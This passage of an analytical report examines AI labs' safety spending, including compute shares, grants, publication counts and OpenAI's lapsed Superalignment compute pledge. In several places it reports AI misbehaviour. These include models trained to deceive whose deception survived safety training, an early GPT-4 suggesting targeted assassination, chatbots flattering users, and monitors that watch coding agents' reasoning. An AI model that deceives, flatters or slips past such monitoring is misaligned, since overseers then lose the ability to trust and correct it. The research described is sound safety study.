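No newer cross-lab count seems to be public. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its share prospectus, as cited in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives 2.2%, which understates Anthropic's safety share because the 119 were counted six months earlier and the company has since moved dozens of people to safety work.

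### Compute

Anthropic has gone further than its rivals on compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 and counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety. That is close to what people usually mean by safety research. As described earlier, safety accounted for 6% of all AI research compute and 12% of AI-run research compute. Anthropic considered these shares conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

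AI-run research is part of the total, so safety must have received less than 6% of the remaining compute. For example, if AI ran a quarter of the research, safety's share of the other three-quarters was 4%. The difference may partly reflect large training runs, which use a great deal of compute and mostly serve capabilities. Safety's share would also be lower in a week with such a run than in a quiet week, even if the safety teams used the same number of processors. One week of data is too little to tell whether 6% is typical.

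Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor these figures. It also expects the figures to change if labs agree to slow down together. The 6% would therefore measure what Anthropic does while competing, which is useful because competition is one of the main reasons to expect labs to underfund safety.

OpenAI's best-known figure, the 20% it reported in August, is the extra compute needed to monitor a model while it runs, as a share of the compute that the monitored model uses. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity, and AI agents investigate whatever looks suspicious. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* stresses that the figure isn't a share of OpenAI's processors, budget or researchers, and that it varies a lot with the workload. It is also unrelated to OpenAI's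 2023 promise to devote 20% of its compute to alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's figures, has sections on how researchers use coding agents and on pacing, but none on how the company divides its compute. Nothing comparable to Anthropic's 6% seems to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI either.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to get figures on compute use from every lab. Each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result, and the company would describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as not advancing capabilities.

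Their example, which uses invented figures, also shows how much the safety share depends on the total it is measured against. In it, a lab spends 64% of all its compute on capabilities research and 4% on other research. That 4% of all compute is about 6% of research compute.

The proposal is meant to check whether labs have slowed down, so it is less suitable for measuring safety spending. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, whereas Anthropic counts work as safety if it serves safety more than capability. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than make the opposite mistake. That makes sense if the worry is that a lab will disguise capabilities research as something else. But a method for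 training models to be more honest might also make them more useful, and a strict rule would then not count it as safety work.

Audits would also leave some error, though Dean and Larsen think strong measures could hold it to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a lab's total compute, the error could be as large as the entire safety budget. It would matter much less for Dean and Larsen's purpose of detecting large cuts in capabilities research.

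### Money

Anthropic's accounts show how much it spends on compute, but not how much of that goes to safety. In 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

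The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose spending on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety research are unclear. The public version describes compute as a single resource shared across all workloads, and Tom's Hardware found no explanation of how Anthropic splits it between training, research and customers.

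If the 6% share from the July figures also applies to the $5.93 billion in the accounts, Anthropic used very roughly $360 million of compute on safety in six months. The true amount could easily be half or double that, because the estimate applies a single July week to the half-year before it and assumes that both figures cover the same kinds of work.

The $360 million of compute comes to about $3 million for each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found, or about $1 million each if Anthropic really had three times as many. Either way, the compute probably costs more than the staff, so a headcount leaves out most of what a lab gives to safety or withholds from it.

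Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety. thezvi points out that it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, although it has signed compute contracts worth roughly $800 billion. Processors are scarcer, since the company says customers want more compute than it has.

Anthropic's revenue figures give a rough idea of the sales it loses by using compute for safety. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on serving them, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. At that rate, the compute that went to safety could have earned roughly $2.4 billion. The actual loss is probably smaller, because extra customers may pay less than existing ones and some research processors may not suit customer work. If Anthropic would otherwise have used the compute for capabilities research, the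 loss is a delay to its next model, which is harder to value in dollars. Still, the estimate helps explain why Anthropic can find safety research expensive even with $132 billion in the bank.

### Grants to outsiders

Labs also pay for safety research elsewhere. The table compares the main grants and fellowships with two much larger funds whose wealth comes from shares in the labs.

| Source of money | Date | Size | Conditions |
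|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | October 2023 | Over $10 million at launch, from labs and philanthropists | For independent researchers |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt | $100,000 to $2 million each for universities, nonprofits and individuals; $150,000 fellowships for graduate students |
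| Anthropic Fellows Program | Announced December 2024 | 10 to 15 people in the first group, at $2,100 a week for six months, plus research costs | Projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities |
| OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | Britain's AI Security Institute runs the fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 and 2026 | About $41 million in 2025; at least $1 billion planned for 2026 | Covers many causes besides AI safety |
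| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Prospectus of October 2026 | 5% of Anthropic's shares | The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them |

The direct grants are small. The two funds from 2023 each started with about $10 million, around 3% of the rough estimate for six months of Anthropic's safety compute. Stipends for 15 Anthropic fellows come to about $0.8 million. Grants of this size cost a lab almost nothing but can matter a lot to a university group with few processors of its own.

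The conditions affect who sets the research agenda. Anthropic's fellows work with a mentor from the company on projects that suit its priorities, and the arrangement also gives Anthropic a long time to assess people it might want to hire. OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project gives the company much less control, because a government institute runs the fund. The Superalignment grants gave OpenAI a level of control somewhere between these two, because it chose the recipients but they stayed at their own institutions.

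The OpenAI Foundation has far more to give than it has given so far. Its 2025 grants came to about 0.02% of its roughly $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, and the $1 billion planned for 2026 would be about 0.6%. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out around 5% of their assets a year. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but a 5% payout would be more than $8 billion a year.

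Critics think the Foundation is giving too slowly by its own standards. If OpenAI succeeds in building AI that transforms the economy, the Foundation will have the most money after the dangerous period, when safety grants can do the least good. If OpenAI's value collapses, the money will be gone. And if the company keeps growing by more than 5% a year, the Foundation could give away 5% annually and still get richer.

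There are two decent replies. The first is that a dollar held in a fast-growing company may become many dollars of grants later, though this is a weaker argument for safety than for medical research, because work on preventing an AI catastrophe has a deadline. The second is that it is hard to give away billions well. Coefficient Giving, an older funder that supports AI safety along with other causes, directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and 2025 was the first year in which it directed more than $1 billion. By comparison, $1 billion from a new foundation is a quick start.

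Anthropic's fund may become just as large. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that 5% of the company's shares will go to it. If the company is worth $2 trillion, that stake is worth about $100 billion. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei has cited the gift as one of the decisions that show Anthropic's good faith. The gift is a cost to the other shareholders. But "public benefit" can cover many causes, so it would be premature to count the $100 billion as safety funding before the fund starts making grants.

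### Donations by lab employees

Founders and employees may eventually give more than the labs do. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Many other employees have pledged shares to charity, and the company rewards them with a special class of shares that carries voting rights on certain matters.

In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many of these donors to spend money on AI policy and worries that too few organisations are ready to use it well. Washington has only a handful of AI safety groups with experienced lobbyists and links to campaign funds. They mostly share one strategy, so a large increase in donations could amplify their message without producing new ideas. Research groups may have a similar problem if donations grow faster than the supply of people who can run good projects.

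A more basic worry is that donors will favour research that suits their employer, even if they act in good faith. People who work at a lab tend to believe that building advanced AI carefully is better than not building it, partly because people who disagree don't apply. They have the same colleagues and sources of information, often use the same advisers on giving, and own shares in the lab. If each of them funds whatever seems most useful, money will go to groups that test the labs' models or improve alignment methods, and little will reach those that want the labs to stop. Over time, a group that depends on such donors may avoid publishing findings that would hurt the lab. Medical education funded by drug companies similarly tends to favour their products, even when the teachers are honest.

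The counterargument is that donors can fund work they believe in without controlling it. Lab employees disagree with one another, and some may give to their employer's critics. Governments and other foundations also pay for safety research, so a group that loses one donor may find another. An employee who sells shares to donate also has less reason to protect the company's value afterwards.

So far, the evidence doesn't fit the simplest version of the worry, which is that the labs will capture safety groups. According to Leicht, prominent safety groups in Washington forcefully rejected a draft federal law that would have overridden many state AI laws, as the industry has long wanted. One of them ran advertisements against a sponsor of the draft. Leicht complains that these groups are too unwilling to compromise, which is nearly the opposite of capture. But the groups took that position before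 most of the expected money had arrived, and lobbying groups may behave differently from research groups.

Over the next few years, it should be possible to test this worry better by checking whether groups that call for binding limits on labs grow more slowly than groups that work with labs. Slower growth would support the worry but not prove it, since donors might think the critics do worse work.

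Some groups refuse the labs' money to protect their independence. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. It still relies on labs for access to their models and for free use of them. A lab that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw that access, which would probably harm METR's work more than losing a single grant.

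### Whether the spending is enough

A lab could double its safety budget and still be in more danger than before if its research didn't keep pace with the growing difficulty of controlling its models. Judging whether a budget is big enough requires knowing how much risk remains.

As an illustration, Gan models a lab that shifts extra compute from its customers to safety research and uses much of it early. In the baseline case, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is only 25%, it falls to 14%. The extra research would be well worth doing in either case, but few people would call a 14% chance of catastrophe safe. These percentages depend on guesses about how well safety research works, which Jones also had to guess when working out how much society should spend.

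The most direct evidence about a real lab concerns Anthropic, which published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

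METR examined Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

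METR's agreement that the risk was low is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic spent enough on safety. If the models were safe mainly because of what they couldn't do, the risk might have been about as low with half the spending. The doubts about monitoring are more informative, because monitoring is something the safety budget was supposed to pay for. But they aren't enough to determine whether the company needed more money, better ideas or more time.

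The protection that comes from models' limited capabilities is also shrinking. Chan and Huamani report that in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work. If it does, Anthropic will soon have to rely much more on alignment training and safeguards to keep the risk low, and a steady 6% of research compute may provide less safety each year.

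## Which kinds of safety research labs publish

Published papers give some idea of which safety problems a lab spends money on. Its total safety budget wouldn't show this, even if it were public. The papers also allow a rough test of the prediction that labs mostly fund the safety research that pays for itself.

### Eighty papers from three labs

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server for research that could make AI systems less likely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They read each paper's title and abstract, put it in the one category that fitted best, and checked their sorting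 with a language model.

They also asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products, and used the answers to predict which kinds the companies would do more of.

| Kind of research | Papers | Main commercial incentive | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's preferences | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive | Stays common |
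| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model's internal workings | 19 | Attracts researchers; may lead to better models | Stays common |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses | Stays common |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Reassures regulators and customers | Stays common |
| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing it | 3 | Weak, since limits may make agents less useful | Some growth |
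| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers | Some growth |
| Safety by design: alternatives to today's training methods | 2 | Weak, since any payoff is distant | Little growth |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Also helps with privacy law | Some growth |
| Model organisms: deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | Negative: bad publicity, regulation and liability | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety: risks when AI systems interact | 0 | Mixed: useful for agents, but blame for failures is unclear | Little growth |
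| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | May allow companies to use models they don't fully trust | Some growth |

The four most common kinds account for 69 of the 80 papers, and most of these kinds have an obvious commercial use. Interpretability fits this pattern least well, because customers rarely notice it and any gains to the product are indirect. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than incentives do. They had left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how a company's concern about risk would affect its choice of topics.

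Labs also have more reason to develop safety evaluations when governments require them, as the European Union does. They may want to write the tests themselves, either because they know their own systems best or because they can then make the tests easy to pass.

The counts are rough. An earlier version, summarised on IAPS's web page for the study, had only 61 papers because a fault in the code excluded some relevant ones. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. Delaney replied that the papers Conmy listed had neither the right search terms in their titles nor a link on the company's website. Anthropic's website also lists some short research updates as papers, while Google DeepMind published similar work as blog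 posts, which the study didn't count. Part of Anthropic's lead in interpretability therefore comes from differences in what each company calls a paper.

### What stays unpublished

Labs keep some robustness research private because it would help people attack their models. They may also hold back methods that make a model both safer and more useful, since competitors would copy them. Some work goes unpublished because nobody wants to spend weeks writing it up. Research with a commercial payoff therefore probably makes up a larger share of the labs' safety work than of their safety papers.

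Labs are even more secretive about capabilities research, so measuring safety as a share of what they publish is misleading. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Finke (2026) had a language model judge whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety, based on their titles. Finke found that Anthropic's safety share had fallen over time while OpenAI's had risen. But commenters pointed out that the search missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that no lab publishes most of its work on making language models more capable.

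*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the papers from five companies (Microsoft and all the labs compared here except xAI) and 12% of those from six American universities. Anthropic reports that 6% of its research compute goes to safety. The 16% and 6% figures cover different companies, periods and definitions, but we would expect safety's share of papers to exceed its share of compute if labs publish safety work more freely than capabilities work.

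Publishing rules also differ between labs and change over time. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite press reports that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons, and note that it had also taken on the Gemini product. Safety researchers Finke knows at the company seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

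Research on harm from products already in use is especially scarce. Only about 4% of the company papers in Strauss and colleagues' data were about areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or false answers. Six covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Labs have the best data on these problems, but a paper about them could become evidence in a lawsuit.

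Accuracy is the one topic on which the companies nearly matched the universities. They published 24 papers on false answers and coding errors and the universities 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation and the universities 53. This is what we would expect from commercial incentives, since customers pay for accurate answers, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. However, the comparison relies on keywords in titles and abstracts, and it can't distinguish research that labs didn't do from research they didn't release.

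### Newer counts and the 2024 predictions

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, counts publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks through May 2026. It builds on a list that Stein-Perlman kept until July 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* separately lists output from 2025, including blog posts.

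| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Arb Research's count for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None listed |

The two lists put the labs in the same or nearly the same order for 2025, but their totals for Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ by about half. Both lists contain errors. One commenter found three invented titles in a section on a different company in Arb Research's review.

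All five labs offer chatbots to the public and have similar reasons to make them reliable, yet their totals in the institute's count range from 0 to 46. Product value can explain why a lab does safety research but not why it publishes the results, because a lab can use a method on its own models without telling anyone. Publishing helps a lab hire researchers and build a reputation for safety, and some labs care about those benefits more than others.

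Neither list sorts the labs' papers into the 2024 categories, so we can test Delaney and colleagues' predictions only indirectly. Their prediction that labs would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising looks accurate. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control from the whole field in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff now mentor outside researchers on it. OpenAI also uses a form of control on its own systems. A monitoring model reads everything its internal coding agents write, including their reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions.

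The prediction about model organisms seems to have been wrong. The same mentoring programmes cover the topic, and Anthropic's alignment blog has several posts on it.

Labs probably still publish little research on safety by design. In 2025, Arb Research found only five outputs on AI with guaranteed safety properties across all organisations. But Google DeepMind includes "robust safety guarantees" among the priorities of its fund for outside researchers, which gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. There is too little evidence to judge how much labs publish on multi-agent safety. Arb Research lists 24 outputs on aligning multiple AI systems, but that figure covers the whole field, not just labs.

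### How human feedback became a product

After its initial training, a language model predicts what text comes next, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Training on human feedback corrects this. A second model learns from people's choices and then scores the language model's answers.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 as alignment research, because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down as a formula. The method later made text predictors pleasant enough for ordinary people to use. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models this way had around 13,000 citations when Strauss and colleagues wrote.

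Training a model to refuse harmful requests also protects a company's reputation. An early version of GPT-4, tuned only to be helpful, suggested targeted assassination to a tester as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to the public, so it had a commercial reason to train the model to refuse such requests.

Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff across the industry work "in some sense" on this kind of alignment, and says that most of the industry funds it. That is more than the 373 safety staff of all kinds in the earlier outside count of four labs. Most of the people doing this alignment work probably think of themselves as improving a product, not as safety staff.

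The commercial incentive is weaker for research that doesn't help current products. People can't give good feedback on work they don't understand, and this will matter more as models become more capable than the people judging them. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that were ready to use over slower, less certain ones like debate. Arb Research lists only six outputs on debate from the whole field in 2025.

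Customers can also reward dishonest answers. Chatbots often agree with whatever opinion a user has expressed, and people who like this may rate those answers highly. Training on their ratings then makes the product more popular but less honest.

### Why labs build misaligned models on purpose

In biology, a model organism is an animal, such as a mouse, that researchers study because experiments on people would be too difficult or dangerous. AI researchers similarly train fairly simple models to deceive or to pursue bad goals, to study those problems before they appear in more capable systems. Anthropic researchers pioneered this work. The 2024 count includes one such paper, in which they trained models to behave deceptively under certain conditions and found that the deception generally survived standard safety training.

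This seems an odd thing for a company to publish. Journalists may report that the company builds deceptive AI without explaining why. Legislators may treat the result as grounds for regulation. If one of the company's products later fails in a similar way, a court may find the company negligent because it knew about the danger. The advocacy groups suing several labs already make a similar allegation.

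Labs may publish anyway for several reasons. The most practical is that a model with a known flaw is useful for testing safety methods. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. If the colleagues fail, their methods aren't ready for a model whose goals nobody knows. A lab needs this information to protect its own products, so Delaney and colleagues may have underestimated the research's commercial value, although the lab could use the results without publishing them.

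Evidence that encourages regulation doesn't hurt a lab that wants regulation, as Anthropic says it does. Rules that bind every lab would also slow its rivals. The results might also weaken the case for regulation. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that if researchers struggled to produce misaligned models, that would suggest alignment is easier than people fear. However, the 2024 result suggested the opposite, and Anthropic published it.

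Staff preferences probably matter too. Researchers who join a lab because they worry about deceptive AI will want to study it, and they might leave if management stopped them from publishing.

I think this research is some of the better evidence that a lab's safety work can go beyond its narrow commercial interest. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could tell whether labs also publish their most embarrassing results.

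### Whether outside money replaces the labs' own

Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, propose that governments and philanthropists fund what the companies neglect. Some people go further and argue that outside funding for commercially useful safety research achieves almost nothing. Their argument has four premises:

1. A lab funds a kind of safety research until spending more would no longer pay off.
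2. When outsiders publish the same kind of research, the lab gains less by doing more of it.
3. The lab therefore cuts its own spending by about as much as the outsiders add.
4. It spends the savings on something else, possibly capabilities research.

Suppose a lab would spend $50 million on making its models harder to trick. A charity funds $20 million of equally useful research, so the lab cuts its own spending to $30 million and the total stays at $50 million. If the charity instead spends $60 million, the lab spends nothing and the total rises by only $10 million. But if the charity puts $20 million into research that no lab would have funded, the total rises by the full $20 million.

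The premise that labs will cut back is the easiest to doubt. It assumes that a lab knows roughly what each project is worth and adjusts its budget when somebody else publishes. Labs may be slower and less calculating, and some leaders fund safety research for reasons besides profit. If a lab treats its safety budget as fixed, its researchers will move to other safety problems when outsiders solve one.

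Outside research can also lead a lab to spend more. The three labs had no papers on control in the 2024 count, and the main paper on the subject at that time came from outside them. Outsiders made the idea concrete, which gave labs something to build on. Funding the early research may therefore have increased the labs' own spending, though funding more of it today might partly replace work the labs would do themselves.

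Who does the work can matter as much as whether somebody does it. A government's test of a dangerous capability isn't interchangeable with a lab's own test if the lab has an incentive to make its version easy. Published work also reaches companies that do little safety research themselves. The replacement argument applies to every lab that would otherwise have developed a published method, since getting it free saves the lab money, but it doesn't apply to a lab that would have spent nothing.

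One argument for withholding useful safety research is that small, visible failures persuade companies and governments to take AI risk seriously, so preventing them may make everyone complacent and reduce spending on safety later. I find this hard to accept, because accidents hurt people, governments may respond to them badly, and a sufficiently capable system might cause a catastrophe without any smaller failure first. The argument is a better reason to be cautious about methods that hide a problem without fixing it.

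The replacement argument seems strong for small improvements to methods that labs already use, like training on human feedback. It is much weaker for independent testing and for ideas that labs haven't yet tried.

### Alignment windfalls

An alignment windfall is a safety method that also makes a company money, the opposite of an alignment tax. Under one definition, a method qualifies if the company expects it both to help align much more advanced AI and to improve the company's finances within 3 to 12 months. Training on human feedback is the standard example. Another is the way Elicit's research assistant breaks a literature review into separate steps. Users can check each step, which makes the product more trustworthy and may make the system easier to supervise.

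Safety methods that are also profitable are worth looking for because companies can only adopt methods they know about. Start-ups tend to plan a few months ahead and keep their discoveries secret, so they may miss these methods or fail to share them. An outsider who finds and publishes one can change what a whole industry does without persuading anyone to make a sacrifice.

Funders can reconcile this with the replacement argument, which is that they should avoid whatever labs would pay for, by paying to discover windfalls and leaving the labs to refine them. The benefit then depends on timing. If labs would have found a method six months later anyway, the funding gains six months of its use. Those months could matter a lot if they come just before a dangerous model, and very little otherwise.

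Windfalls also have a downside, because a method that makes models more useful can speed up the race. For example, Delaney and colleagues expect better interpretability to help companies design more capable models.

Whether a safety method helps or hurts a lab commercially depends partly on the law. Several governments are considering rules that would require companies to explain decisions made by AI. A lab with poor interpretability tools might fear that progress in the field would bring such rules sooner. A lab with the best tools might welcome the rules because it could comply more cheaply than its rivals. It would then have a commercial reason to fund research it might otherwise have neglected.

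## What became of public promises on safety resources

Labs have sometimes announced what they would spend on safety or give up for it. No law required most of these promises, and several would have been expensive to keep, so whether labs kept them is fairly direct evidence of how much a lab will do for safety voluntarily.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets out a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' work, search automatically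 for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests could catch them.

Because a plan like this needs computing power at least as much as staff, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI already had, or had arranged to get, in July 2023. This limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post's headline, for instance, referred to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The pledge also had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

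These readings differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's processors could supply 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, and that this capacity then doubled every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 | 100% |
| Safety gets 20% of everything | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
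| Safety gets 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| Safety gets 5% of the July 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |

Under the most generous reading, safety researchers would get 15 times as much compute as under the least generous one. Under the least generous reading, OpenAI could also wait until the fourth year to provide all 20 units, which would be 2.5% of that year's compute.

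### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. It could ask for more processors between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its requests were refused, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was also involved in the decisions.

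The team did publish some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. If they are right, the pledge depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company. Sources said he was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he never returned to work after Altman came back. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case OpenAI probably never set aside the compute it had pledged.

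Two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker gave a more precise figure for the team's share, around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so a share counted in chips would overstate what the team could run.

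Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team, ten months after announcing it, and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. It planned to fold their work into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

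Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. That shifted effort from the research a lab has the least commercial reason to fund to research it needs before it can sell its next product.

### Whether OpenAI broke the pledge

In August 2024, Altman reaffirmed OpenAI's pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That summer, OpenAI also told a group of US senators that it was still upholding the pledge, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

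The 2023 announcement supports part of this defence. OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem rather than to one team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", although the opening paragraph mentions the new team and the 20% in the same sentence. But the problem was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than "AI safety", the phrase OpenAI used later. The announcement described work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as additional to this effort.

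The broader definition could make the pledge very easy to keep. If monitoring counts as AI safety and adds about 20% to the compute that the monitored models use, monitoring alone may already have used more than a fifth of the compute the company had in July 2023. The company could then have kept the pledge without running any alignment experiments.

The pledge's four years don't end until July 2027, so on the most literal reading OpenAI can't yet have missed its target. Most of the evidence against it comes from anonymous sources, several of whom feared losing their jobs or shares. But Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI answered by explaining what the pledge covered without saying how much compute the team had received. It seems that OpenAI broke the promise as its own researchers understood it, and that outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the promise as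 it now describes it, because it hasn't published the figures.

### OpenAI's other safety teams

Superalignment had the shortest life of OpenAI's well-known safety teams, but others also ended in reorganisations.

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 to work on healthcare. By then OpenAI had spread the team's work across teams responsible for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, made decisions about it. OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025.

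OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and other departments absorbed its staff. The company created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, so disbanding it probably ended little technical research.

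Closing a team needn't reduce the amount of safety research, because its members can continue their work under other managers. By the Future of Life Institute's count, OpenAI's safety papers peaked in 2024, the year it closed its Superalignment team, and stayed well above their 2023 level in 2025. Some of the 2024 papers must have come from work the team had begun, but the 2025 papers suggest that research didn't stop.

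A separate team has two advantages. Its leader can argue for compute without also having to deliver a product, and outsiders can see when the team shrinks. Once OpenAI spreads safety staff across the company, a manager can gradually move them to other work without outsiders noticing. OpenAI still has formal reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of a model's development, which may go to the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These bodies review models but do not guarantee any team a budget.

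### Anthropic's promise to pause

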